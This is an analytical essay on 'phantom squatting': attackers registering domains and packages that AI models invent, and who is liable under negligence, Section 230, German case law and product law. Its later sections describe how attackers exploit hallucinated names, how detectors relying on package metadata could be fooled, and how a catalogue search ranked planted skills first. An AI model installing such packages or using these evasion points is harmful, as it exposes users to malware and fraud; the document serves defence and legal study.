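Unit 42 counted about 250,000 unregistered domains that its two models had invented for 913 brands, although its breakdown supports at most 87,630. The wholesale price of a .com domain has been slightly over $10 a year since September 2024, and registrars add a margin, so a buyer would pay at least about $10 a year for each domain.

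The table compares buying every name with filing a UDRP complaint, at WIPO's usual fee of $1,500, each time somebody else registers one. Unit 42 doesn't report how often domains are taken, so the table uses Churilov's rate for packages, which is 1.1% in about six months, or 2.2% a year if the pace holds.

| | Unit 42's headline count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered invented domains | 250,000 | 87,630 |
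| Cost of buying them all, per year | $2.5 million | $876,300 |
| Average per brand | 274 names | 96 names |
| Cost per brand, per year | $2,740 | $960 |
| Names per brand that others would claim in a year | about 6 | about 2 |
| UDRP fees if each needed its own complaint | $9,000 | $3,000 |

On these figures, buying costs about a third as much as complaining, even before lawyers' fees. But a brand has grounds for a complaint only if the claimant abuses the name, and Churilov could confirm malware under only one of the 25 claimed names. If that share is typical, a brand with 274 invented names would need to file a complaint roughly once every four years. The fees would average about $360 a year, and buying would cost more than seven times as much. The true share of hostile claims is somewhere between these two cases, but nobody can say where because nobody has looked inside 22 of the 25 packages.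 Domains may also differ from packages in either direction. They cost money, which deters casual claimants, but a domain that resembles a bank's is worth more to a thief than most package names.

A brand could also buy domains selectively. Unit 42 gives priority to domains that a model produces even at its most predictable setting and to those that more than one model produces. The fake marketplace domain met both conditions three weeks before an attacker registered it. Buying a few such names for each brand would cost little.

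A brand can also watch for new registrations and wait to spend money until somebody claims a name. Unit 42 monitors registrations and noticed the marketplace domain on the day the attacker bought it, and the fake postal app's domain within hours. But attackers often had a working page up within hours, and in the marketplace case the attacker had put the phishing software on the server before buying the domain. Monitoring can shorten an attack, but it can't prevent the first losses.

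### Is a brand careless if it doesn't buy?

The law generally does not require one party to prevent another's crime, but there are exceptions for a defendant who created the danger or has a special relationship with the victim. The bank in the login case did not create the danger, but its customer could at least argue that their relationship required the bank to take precautions.

Under the classic American test of reasonable precaution, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the size of the expected loss multiplied by its probability. In Churilov's data, the chance that a hostile person claims a given name is about 0.09% a year if the confirmed case was the only one, and 2% if all the uninspected packages were also hostile. At $10 a name, buying is therefore worthwhile if a hostile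 claim would cost its victims more than $11,400 under the first assumption, or $500 under the second. Two consumers like the one in the login case would together lose $16,000, which exceeds both thresholds.

The consumer's lawyer has an argument, but it is weaker than it appears from the sums, because the bank can't buy a name it hasn't thought of. Unit 42 compiled its list by asking roughly 750 questions per brand, many of which no customer would ask. A bank that bought the whole list would own many names that could never have caused a loss, and it might still not own the one that caused the consumer's loss.

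The duty would also put the cost on the bank, which did not cause the error. The bank neither trained the model nor chose to answer the customer's question from the model's memory. The burden would be heaviest for small banks, because models give more wrong addresses for them and they have fewer staff to deal with the problem. Banks often have a reason to act even without a new duty, because US rules on electronic payments usually require them to refund a customer when a thief has used stolen login details.

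The answer should change when the bank has a specific warning. Suppose that a month before the loss, a researcher had written to tell the bank that several chatbots were giving customers this address as its login page and that the domain was for sale. The bank would have known which domain to buy, and could have removed the danger for $10. If it ignored the letter, it would have trouble justifying its inaction. Pressing the AI companies to correct the answer or warning customers could also have been an acceptable response.

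In the package and agent cases, which involve no brand owner, only the registry, the developer or a volunteer could have taken the name.

### Does a developer have to claim or suppress its model's inventions?

A developer is in a weaker position than a bank because the error is its own. Its best defence is that it can deal with the problem without owning any names. It can keep a list of names that its model tends to invent and check each answer against the list before the user sees it. If the list was compiled before an attacker published a package under one of those names, it will still catch the name, whereas a check that the package exists will not. Compiling the list costs a few hundred dollars at most with a question set like Churilov's, and keeping an entry costs nothing, whereas a domain costs $10 a year to renew.

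New models strengthen the case for filtering invented names over buying them. Churilov compared pairs of models and found that, on average, 22% of the names invented by either model were invented by both. At that rate, if the two lists were equally long, a defender who had claimed every name one model invented would have covered only about 36% of the other's. The overlap was lower, at 18%, for two models from the same company, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. New software has a similar effect, since Spira and colleagues found that models mostly get the addresses of recently popular projects wrong. The developer has to retest every release, but a brand would have to keep buying names.

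However, once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't filter the answers that other people's copies give. Claiming a dangerous name, or persuading a registry to block it, may then be the only precaution left. Claiming a name also protects the users of every other model that invents it, which is the best argument for the large AI companies to pay jointly for the few names that all their models invent.

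Negligence law normally lets defendants choose how to take care, so a developer has no duty to register anything if it takes another precaution that works. A developer is much harder to defend if it knows its model keeps producing a particular false login address and neither suppresses the address nor tells the bank. Telling the bank takes one email, and the bank can then decide whether to spend the $10 to register the address.

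This doesn't settle the package case, where the developer had never come across the name and testing might not have revealed it. In the agent case, the developer could have taken a precaution that needs no list. The attacker's package was three weeks old, and an agent could ask the user before installing any package published within, say, the past month. A patient attacker could wait out the month, but that would give the registry and security companies more time to find the malware.

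### Hoarding

A legal duty to register names would create a market for them. If banks risked liability unless they owned a few hundred addresses, other people could buy those addresses first and sell them to the banks. This would be bad faith under the UDRP, but a seller could ask $800, about half the fee for a complaint, and many banks would pay. On package registries, a hoarder doesn't even have to spend $10. The registry would also struggle to tell hoarders from defenders, because a hoarder's empty package looks just like a researcher's.

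A list of names that a registry or an AI company blocks is better than a rule that rewards private owners, because nobody can sell a place on a blocklist.

### When a parked name lapses

A buyer can register a domain for at most ten years at a time, so every defensive registration ends unless somebody keeps paying. American law has a rule that fits defenders who stop paying: a person who volunteers to protect others must take reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness leaves those people in greater danger than before or if they relied on the protection.

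A researcher who parks an unused name and later drops it usually leaves things as they were and owes nothing. But in the meantime, other people's software may come to depend on the placeholder, as happened with Lanyado's, and other defenders may stop watching the name. Unit 42, for instance, takes a domain off its watch list once it finds that the new owner is harmless, and it counts defensive buyers as harmless. If the buyer lets the domain go a year later, an attacker can take it with nobody watching. Before letting a domain lapse, a careful researcher would check whether current models still produce it, then offer it to the brand owner or ask the registry to block it. Package names are easier because a placeholder doesn't expire, so its owner only has to leave it in place.

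The duty is strongest for a company that abandons a domain it once used itself. Suppose a bank moved its login page to a new address after a merger and let the old domain lapse to save money. A thief then registers the old domain, and a model trained on old pages sends customers there. The bank knew the exact name, had taught its customers to trust it, and could have kept it for about $10 a year. Commercial services make the lapse even harder to excuse. According to the article in Managing IP, GlobalBlock has caught more than 10,000 unauthorised domains as they expired. It can't catch domains that combine a brand with another word, so a bank whose old address had that form would have had to keep paying for it.

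## Whether the answer counts as the developer's own statement

The consumer in the login case can complain that the developer's chatbot gave a false answer to a plain question, whether or not the developer should have bought or blocked the domain. The developer's first defence would be that it only passes on information from elsewhere, as a search engine does. Registries and registrars can often use that defence because their customers supply the names and files, but a developer can use it only if somebody else supplied the answer. If the answer is the developer's own statement, the consumer still has to succeed under the ordinary law on false statements.

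### Why immunity depends on who spoke

A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints. A newsagent who sells the paper is traditionally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, what it contained. Newsagents can't read every page they sell, and if they had to, they would stock fewer papers. These reasons don't apply to authors, who choose the words and can check them.

In the United States, section 230 protects an online service only for information that "another information content provider" supplied. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as its provider, so a service that helps to write a harmful text can lose this protection even if a user wrote most of it. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that applied this definition to the data company LiveRamp because it was partly responsible for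 creating the dossiers in its marketplace.

The EU's Digital Services Act shields services that carry, temporarily store or host information that their users supply. It doesn't assign search engines to any of these groups, so courts classify them case by case. Neither law's drafters had chatbots in mind, since even the EU's Act predates ChatGPT by a few weeks.

### The Munich judgment against Google

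On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false statements that had appeared in AI Overviews. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publishing house's name. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It then listed supposed tricks, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and gave advice for customers. A second version six days later added unexpected bills after telephone calls. The model had confused the publishers with other companies. One source it linked to, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

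The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishing house with a dubious firm.

The publishers had asked for an interim injunction, a provisional order that a German court can grant without a full trial if the claimant makes the facts credible. The court barred Google from repeating eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused two requests, one because an alleged link with a debt collector wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the other because the statement didn't appear in the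 overviews.

German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes an infringement, from an indirect one, who contributes to somebody else's. Under a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a search engine that lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer, mainly because its overview contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overview also had its own wording and structure and ended with its own advice. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone controlled its algorithms, so the judges held it responsible for the result.

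The judges also explained why the reasoning behind the 2018 ruling didn't help Google. A search engine can't investigate pages whose authors it has no contact with, but Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on. People need search engines to use the internet, but they managed without AI summaries. The court also noted that no linked site had made the false connection, so the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google weren't liable.

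The Digital Services Act didn't protect Google either, because Google hadn't merely hosted someone else's text. The court noted that the Act in any case leaves national courts free to order a service to end an infringement. In a headnote to the official German text, LG München I (2026), an editor treats the refusal of this protection as one of the case's two main points.

Google's argument about users matters most for hallucinated addresses. Google said the links showed readers where the information came from, and added at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but a reader's chance to disprove a statement generally doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already protect people from false front-page headlines that make sense by themselves, even if the article inside corrects them. The overview was just as self-contained and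 gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

A victim of phantom squatting could quote most of this reasoning, but the case was about defamation. The false statements were about the publishers, and nobody in the case had lost money by believing them. An interim injunction doesn't require proof of carelessness or award compensation. German tort law protects a company's reputation, but it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Under section 675 of the German Civil Code, a person who gives advice isn't liable for losses from following it unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. A German consumer could therefore establish that the login address was the developer's own statement and still have no basis for claiming the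 $8,000.

The publishers had also complained before they sued. The judges thought it might make sense to require a provider to check a statement only after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide. That limit, if a later court adopts it, would protect the developer in the login case, who had never heard of the false address.

Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. It told The Decoder that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and full proceedings must follow unless it accepts the interim order as final. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

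### How far other German courts agree

The Regional Court of Aachen followed Munich on 24 September 2026 (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in full paragraphs, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The judges remarked that Google could have learned the text was false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Spracklen and colleagues found that models can often recognise their own hallucinated package names when asked, so the remark could also be a problem for developers of coding assistants, but only after someone has complained.

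A judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm of 12 May 2026, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, is closer to the case of a deceived user. The chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website had falsely stated that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own accurate texts. The court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly stopped the error with an instruction to the model and a keyword filter.

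The clinic also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges found no evidence that this is generally known. In their view, many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and a clinic that expected distrust would hardly have installed a chatbot. They did not decide whether a slanted question that provokes a wrong answer would change the result. The consumer in the login case asked a neutral question, unlike some of Unit 42's test prompts. The clinic case is easier than the login case in one respect, because the clinic's chatbot was describing the clinic itself. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the clinic case was on appeal by mid-June, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

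Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German courts converging and adds two rulings from September 2025. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up. A Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle under competition law but ruled against the doctors who had complained about an AI overview of a medical procedure, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports.

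The list leaves out LG Berlin II (2026), which points the other way. Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin court rejected a perfume company's attempt to stop Google's AI from naming cheap imitations of its scents. The judges had to decide whether Google was using the company's trademarks in its own commercial communication. They thought a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write its own content. They also thought the content depends on what other people have published, whereas the Munich judges had stressed Google's control of the algorithms.

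SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the two courts' decisions by arguing that the further a text moves from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own. The perfume answers largely repeated the search results, while the Munich overview didn't. That reading fits the facts, although the Berlin judges' view of what users expect is hard to reconcile with Munich's. The disagreement matters less for a hallucinated address, because no third party has published anything for the model to summarise.

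### Section 230 and generated text

Developers have a respectable argument for section 230 immunity in the United States, which is that every word a model produces derives from text other people wrote and the user chooses the subject. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as a passive means of delivery, indifferent to content. The comparison is indirect, since *Taamneh* was about liability for helping terrorists and the Court didn't apply section 230.

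Two older appeals decisions help developers more. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's automatic excerpt placed a man's name beside words about a child sex offence from an unrelated case, and section 230 protected Google. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), dishonest locksmiths had published false locations, which search engines turned into pins on a map. The court held that converting other people's information into a new form by neutral means didn't make it the search engines' own. A practical argument for immunity is that a developer that could be sued over any wrong answer might stop answering useful questions.

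The argument against immunity is that section 230 protects a company only for content from another provider, and often no one else wrote the sentence that caused the harm. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, told The Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". The magazine Reason quotes his remark but doubts that a company must answer for everything its AI creates, even if the AI is the speaker. During a 2023 hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes new text does more than select and arrange content, and so falls outside the protection. Neither Cox's comment nor Gorsuch's binds a court.

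The most relevant ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal trial court in California. Investors who lost money through fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had written some of the false text from the fraudsters' instructions. In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case under section 230, because on those facts the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by people whose likenesses fraudsters had used in similar advertisements. They complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

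Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, writes that *Bouck* could be read to leave new output unprotected while verbatim copies keep their immunity. The claim against the developer in the login case would be stronger on this point, because Meta's tool worked from a fraudster's message and the chatbot had none. But a claimant who gets past section 230 can still lose. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law bars such state-law claims. That obstacle wouldn't affect a claim over a stolen bank balance, though others might.

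In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's liability shield to generative AI this early in a case. No federal appeals court appears to have settled whether the shield applies.

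Even a developer that eventually wins on section 230 may now have to spend more on litigation first. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in litigation against social media companies, that section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses its section 230 argument early will therefore usually have to keep defending the case before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon object in *Section 230 stories* that early dismissal of bad claims was the law's main benefit.

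Developers who claim section 230 protection have to present an answer as other people's information, which conflicts with claiming First Amendment protection for it as their own expression. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring warned that AI features that produce new output might lose both protections.

### Careless answers and the duty to a stranger

Without immunity, the consumer would probably sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss. It is one of the main exceptions to the rule against recovering pure economic loss. In Canada the claimant has to prove five things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Queen v. Cognos* (1993):

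1. The parties had a relationship close enough to create a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it carelessly.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The claimant lost something as a result.

A Canadian tribunal applied this test to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

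The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. DLA Piper compares the Hamm ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision and suggests that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. It also points to a 2025 California statute, AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

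*Moffatt* gives the consumer in the login case only limited support. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was answering a paying customer about its own fares, which it knew better than anyone. A general chatbot answers anyone's questions on any subject, often for free, and its developer has no special access to a bank's records.

English and American law have long dealt with free information given to strangers. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of its customers was creditworthy. The bank gave a favourable reference for free, the customer failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who undertakes to give careful information can owe a duty of care even without a contract or payment. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

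Many American courts follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business to guide others in business transactions. The defendant must have meant to guide the claimant or a limited group that includes the claimant. Free information can qualify, because giving it in the course of business counts as a financial interest. The business transaction requirement fits the programmer's firm in the package case better than a consumer logging in to a personal account.

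The requirement of a limited group is meant to prevent one careless statement from creating liability to an unlimited number of people. Courts have often applied it to published information. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an early electronic news service lost money after relying on a misleading report. A New York court held that the publisher owed him no duty of care, just as it owed none to a newspaper reader. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would cite this case first to argue that it owes them no such duty either.

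The better view is that a chatbot's answer differs from a news report. The developer invites questions and, though it has a huge number of users, sends each answer only to the person who asked. When the question is where to log in to a bank, that person's next action and likely loss are obvious. A court could limit the duty to answers that a user will obviously act on at once, such as login addresses and installation commands, so that developers wouldn't have to guarantee every fact in a history essay. Even this limited duty would be new to most American courts, and some would probably reject it.

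The consumer would then have to prove carelessness, not just a wrong answer, since even a careful adviser makes mistakes. The strongest evidence would be that the chatbot answered from memory when it could have searched. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, one coding assistant usually found the right repository when it searched and almost never when it didn't. Whether searching would work as well for bank addresses is untested, and search results may contain fake pages.

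### What the warnings in *Walters* achieved

The developer would rely on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and ChatGPT had invented the accusation. OpenAI won without a ruling on section 230.

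The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. One of ChatGPT's replies stated that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had a copy of the complaint and soon established that the accusation was false. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. The judge declined to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligent in itself, particularly as OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warn about them. Walters had suffered no damage either, since Riehl never published the claim.

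*Walters* has less force in the login case. Riehl doubted the answer and had the document to check it against, while the consumer believed the address and had asked the chatbot because they didn't have the right one. The consumer had also seen only the general notice, which appears beneath every answer and so doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong ones. Even so, a court that followed *Walters* on carelessness could rule for the developer, because the consumer would need to identify a precaution that OpenAI's competitors or a sensible developer would have taken.

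The German judges in Munich and Hamm gave much less weight to what users know about AI than the *Walters* court did. Part of the difference is that Walters had to prove carelessness, which the German injunctions didn't require. A deceived user seeking money would also have to prove carelessness, so *Walters* is the closer precedent on that point. A developer's terms of use may contain further warnings and exclusions, but whether these bind the user is a separate question.

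### A copied link, a summarised number and an invented address

Suppose first that the chatbot in the login case had searched the web and copied the address of a fake bank page from the results, as Perplexity did when it gave researchers a phishing link. Somebody else supplied the address, so section 230 would probably protect the developer. A German court could treat the link as an ordinary search result, which would leave the developer with no duty to act until someone reported it. The legal position changes if the chatbot adds that this is the bank's official site. Only the developer's system made that assurance, and the consumer may have relied on it more than on the link.

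A false telephone number from planted web pages, like the one Alex Rivlin called for his cruise shuttle, is the hardest of these cases. The scammer supplied both the number and the claim that it belongs to the company, and the AI only rewrote them as one confident sentence. *Marshall's Locksmith* favours immunity, since the search engines there also gave a fraudster's false information a new form. *Bouck* weighs against immunity if the court focuses on who wrote the final words. Under the Berlin judges' approach, the summary remains a search result. The Munich judges' reasoning could support either result, because they stressed the overview's independent wording but gave most weight to statements that were absent from the sources, and here the sources contained the false statement.

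With the search-based answer, the claimant can also make the specific criticism that the developer could have compared the number with the one on the company's own website. The claimant may therefore have better proof of carelessness than in the other two situations, even though the "own statement" argument is weaker.

When the model makes up the address, the developer can hardly attribute it to anyone else. The bank never used the address, and no page linked to it. The attacker bought the domain and built the page but didn't supply the chatbot's answer, which the model generated from its training. The developer can argue that the model learned its naming patterns from other people's text, but a novelist also learns English from other people, and nobody credits them with writing the novel. Section 230 protects the developer only if someone else provided the information, and learning a pattern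 from millions of real addresses isn't the same as being given this false one.

The developer's remaining argument is that the harm came from the attacker's page, which is third-party content. The consumer can answer that the claim concerns the false statement that this page was the bank's login page. That statement originated with the model, whereas the false information in *Marshall's Locksmith* came from the locksmiths. The Berlin court's reasoning offers the developer little help because it depended on Google summarising what others had published. The same analysis applies to the package case, in which the model supplied both the package name and the command to install it.

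The developer has a different defence in the agent case. The hallucinated name is as much the developer's own as in the package case, but no person read it before the agent installed the package. Negligent misrepresentation requires someone to have relied on the statement, and the programmer relied instead on the agent to do a job. The firm would have to sue over what the agent did, either in ordinary negligence or for a defective product. Section 230 would be a poor defence to that claim, since installing a package on a customer's computer isn't publishing.

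## Whether a hallucinated name is a defect in a product

Product liability has two advantages over a claim for careless advice for the victims of a hallucinated name. They don't have to show that anyone read or believed the name, which was the firm's difficulty in the agent case, and under strict liability they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. They must still show that the AI service is a product, that a defect in it caused the loss, and that product law compensates that kind of loss. Most claims over hallucinated names fail on the last point. The other two still matter because a bill in the US Congress would let people recover lost money.

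### Books, charts and chatbots

American courts built product liability around physical goods such as cars and bottles, and they have struggled with goods that cause harm through what they tell people. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, because strict liability would discourage writers from sharing them. It also held that the publisher, which hadn't written or edited the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

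The mushroom hunters' best precedents in *Winter* concerned aeronautical charts. Several courts in the 1980s had held that the chart maker Jeppesen could be strictly liable when pilots using its charts crashed. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen could be liable even though it had accurately reproduced a flawed government landing procedure. The *Winter* court accepted those cases but distinguished the encyclopedia from a chart. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software that fails at its purpose might be a product.

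A chatbot's answer resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. In the login case, the address appears in a few lines of prose, like an encyclopedia entry, but the consumer follows it immediately and without interpretation, as a pilot follows a chart. The installation command in the package case is even more like a tool, since its only use is to be run. In the agent case, the software picks a name and acts on it without anyone reading it, so it is more like an autopilot than a chart.

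Courts have reached different results on software that gives guidance. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that scores defendants for judges deciding on pretrial release wasn't a product under New Jersey's statute, partly because it supplies information and guidance. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued after he died by suicide following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling, and no American appeals court appears to have decided since then whether a chatbot is a product.

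Under *Garcia*, a lot depends on how the claimant describes the fault. Saying that the chatbot gave a false address is a complaint about expression, while saying that the developer let it answer login questions from memory when it could have searched is a complaint about the app, even if the event is the same. A developer will object that anyone can turn a false sentence into a design fault this way, and the publisher in *Winter* could have said the same if accused of failing to use a fact-checker. But the publisher would have had to hire a mycologist for each mushroom book, while a developer can make one software change that applies to every answer. That seems a good reason to treat installation commands and agents' actions as products, but a weaker one for ordinary answers, which no single check can cover.

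### What makes a design defective

A product can be defective because the maker built one copy badly, because the design is unsafe, or because a needed warning is missing. Every copy of a model has the same tendency to invent names, so the complaint is most naturally about the design. American courts use two tests for design defects, and states differ on which they prefer.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The developer in the login case would argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. But expecting a mistake doesn't mean expecting an attacker to exploit it, and nearly all the programmers who talked to Spracklen's team had thought only of the mistake. However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience,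 and few jurors have a settled idea of how a coding agent should choose a package.

The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. In most states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product or costing too much. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the harm can require the manufacturer to justify the design. In every state, the alternative must be one that would have made a difference to this claimant. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law, a warning such as the notice under the chat window generally doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed.

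### How well the safer designs work

The most thoroughly tested alternative for packages stops the model from writing an invented name. A language model writes in fragments of a few characters, scoring every possible next fragment at each step. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stays idle until the model begins a package name inside an installation command. It then checks each candidate fragment against the list of all packages on PyPI, 706,618 at the time, and removes any that cannot lead to a listed name. It also lets the model end the name only when it matches a listed name in full.

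The researchers tried the method on five freely downloadable models from 2023 and 2024. It cut the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3.25 and 8.39% to zero for all five. Four of the models recommended packages about as often as before, and one did so more often. Answers took 7 to 28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds, and scores on a standard coding test didn't change. Retraining, which Spracklen's team had tried on two of these models, left 2.66 and 10.27% of packages invented and cut one model's score on the coding test from 72.6 to 45.7%. Asking the models to check their own answers helped only a little.

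The low cost of this alternative design strongly favors a claimant. But all five models are small, and Liu and colleagues tested only Python installation commands in a chat, not agents or the files in which programmers list the packages a project needs. They also measured whether a name exists, not whether it belongs to the right package. A model that can't write the invented name has to write a real one, and may pick the wrong one. Only a company that controls how the model generates text can install the check, which excludes many deployers that use another company's model over the internet.

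An assistant can instead search for a repository before downloading it. Spira and colleagues compared two versions of the coding assistant Cursor CLI, from January and April 2026, using the same model and project. They tried three wordings of the request, 20 times each.

| Request | January version: wrong address | April version: wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order to copy the project | 65 to 75%, depending on the wording | 5.6% |
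| Request to "write" a command that copies it | same range | 60% |
| Request to "print" a command that copies it | same range | 90% |

The January version searched in at most 15% of runs and never gave the right address. The April version searched in 95% of runs after the direct order, but in only 10% when the user asked it to print the command. The test covered few runs, one model and one project, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 5.6 and 90% is too wide to be chance. The gap also gives a claimant an argument, because the assistant could already search, and whether it did depended on a choice of verb that no user would think important.

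Spira and colleagues propose building the search into the download tool, so that it runs whatever the wording, but they didn't test this. The choice of model also matters. In the April version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong address in 155 usable runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched less than half as often, was wrong 71.5% of the time. Searching can still fail. For one project that shared its name with another, all three models tested gave the wrong address about half the time, even with a wording that had made them search reliably elsewhere.

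If a claimant's loss came before April, American federal courts don't admit the later safety improvement as proof that the old version was defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. They can admit it to show that the improvement was feasible, if the developer disputes that.

### Once an attacker owns the name

All these results concern names that nobody had claimed. In the three invented cases, an attacker had already taken the name, and most of the checks fail.

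Once an attacker's package is on PyPI, its name is on PackMonitor's list of permitted names, and the program lets it through. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, call a plain registry check "structurally blind" to such names. They added a check of each package's registry record, including its age, number of releases, author and summary. In 1,734 samples of AI-written code, it flagged ten cases that the plain check had missed, all involving the same two packages. Neither package was in a public malware database at the time, and the researchers don't allege that either is hostile. Their system put the probability of a problem at about 30%, which might justify asking the user but not blocking the package.

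*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found a larger blind spot in existence checks. In 385 runs with two small models, the paper's detector flagged package names 179 times, and in 90 of those the package existed, so an existence check would have passed it. The figure overstates the danger, because a single package accounted for 36 of the 90 flags, and the researchers treated packages as suspicious because their records were thin, without showing that anyone had put malware in them. About 82% of the detector's judgement rested on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to a GitHub page, both of which an attacker could arrange in an afternoon.

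Searching can also lead to the attacker. When Spira and colleagues claimed hallucinated names for three real skills on ClawHub, the catalogue's search ranked the false skill first each time, with a score 2.3 to 2.9 times the runner-up's. The real skills, whose documentation was in Chinese, didn't appear in the top ten for an English request. An assistant that searched before installing would have found the false skill and had good reason to trust it.

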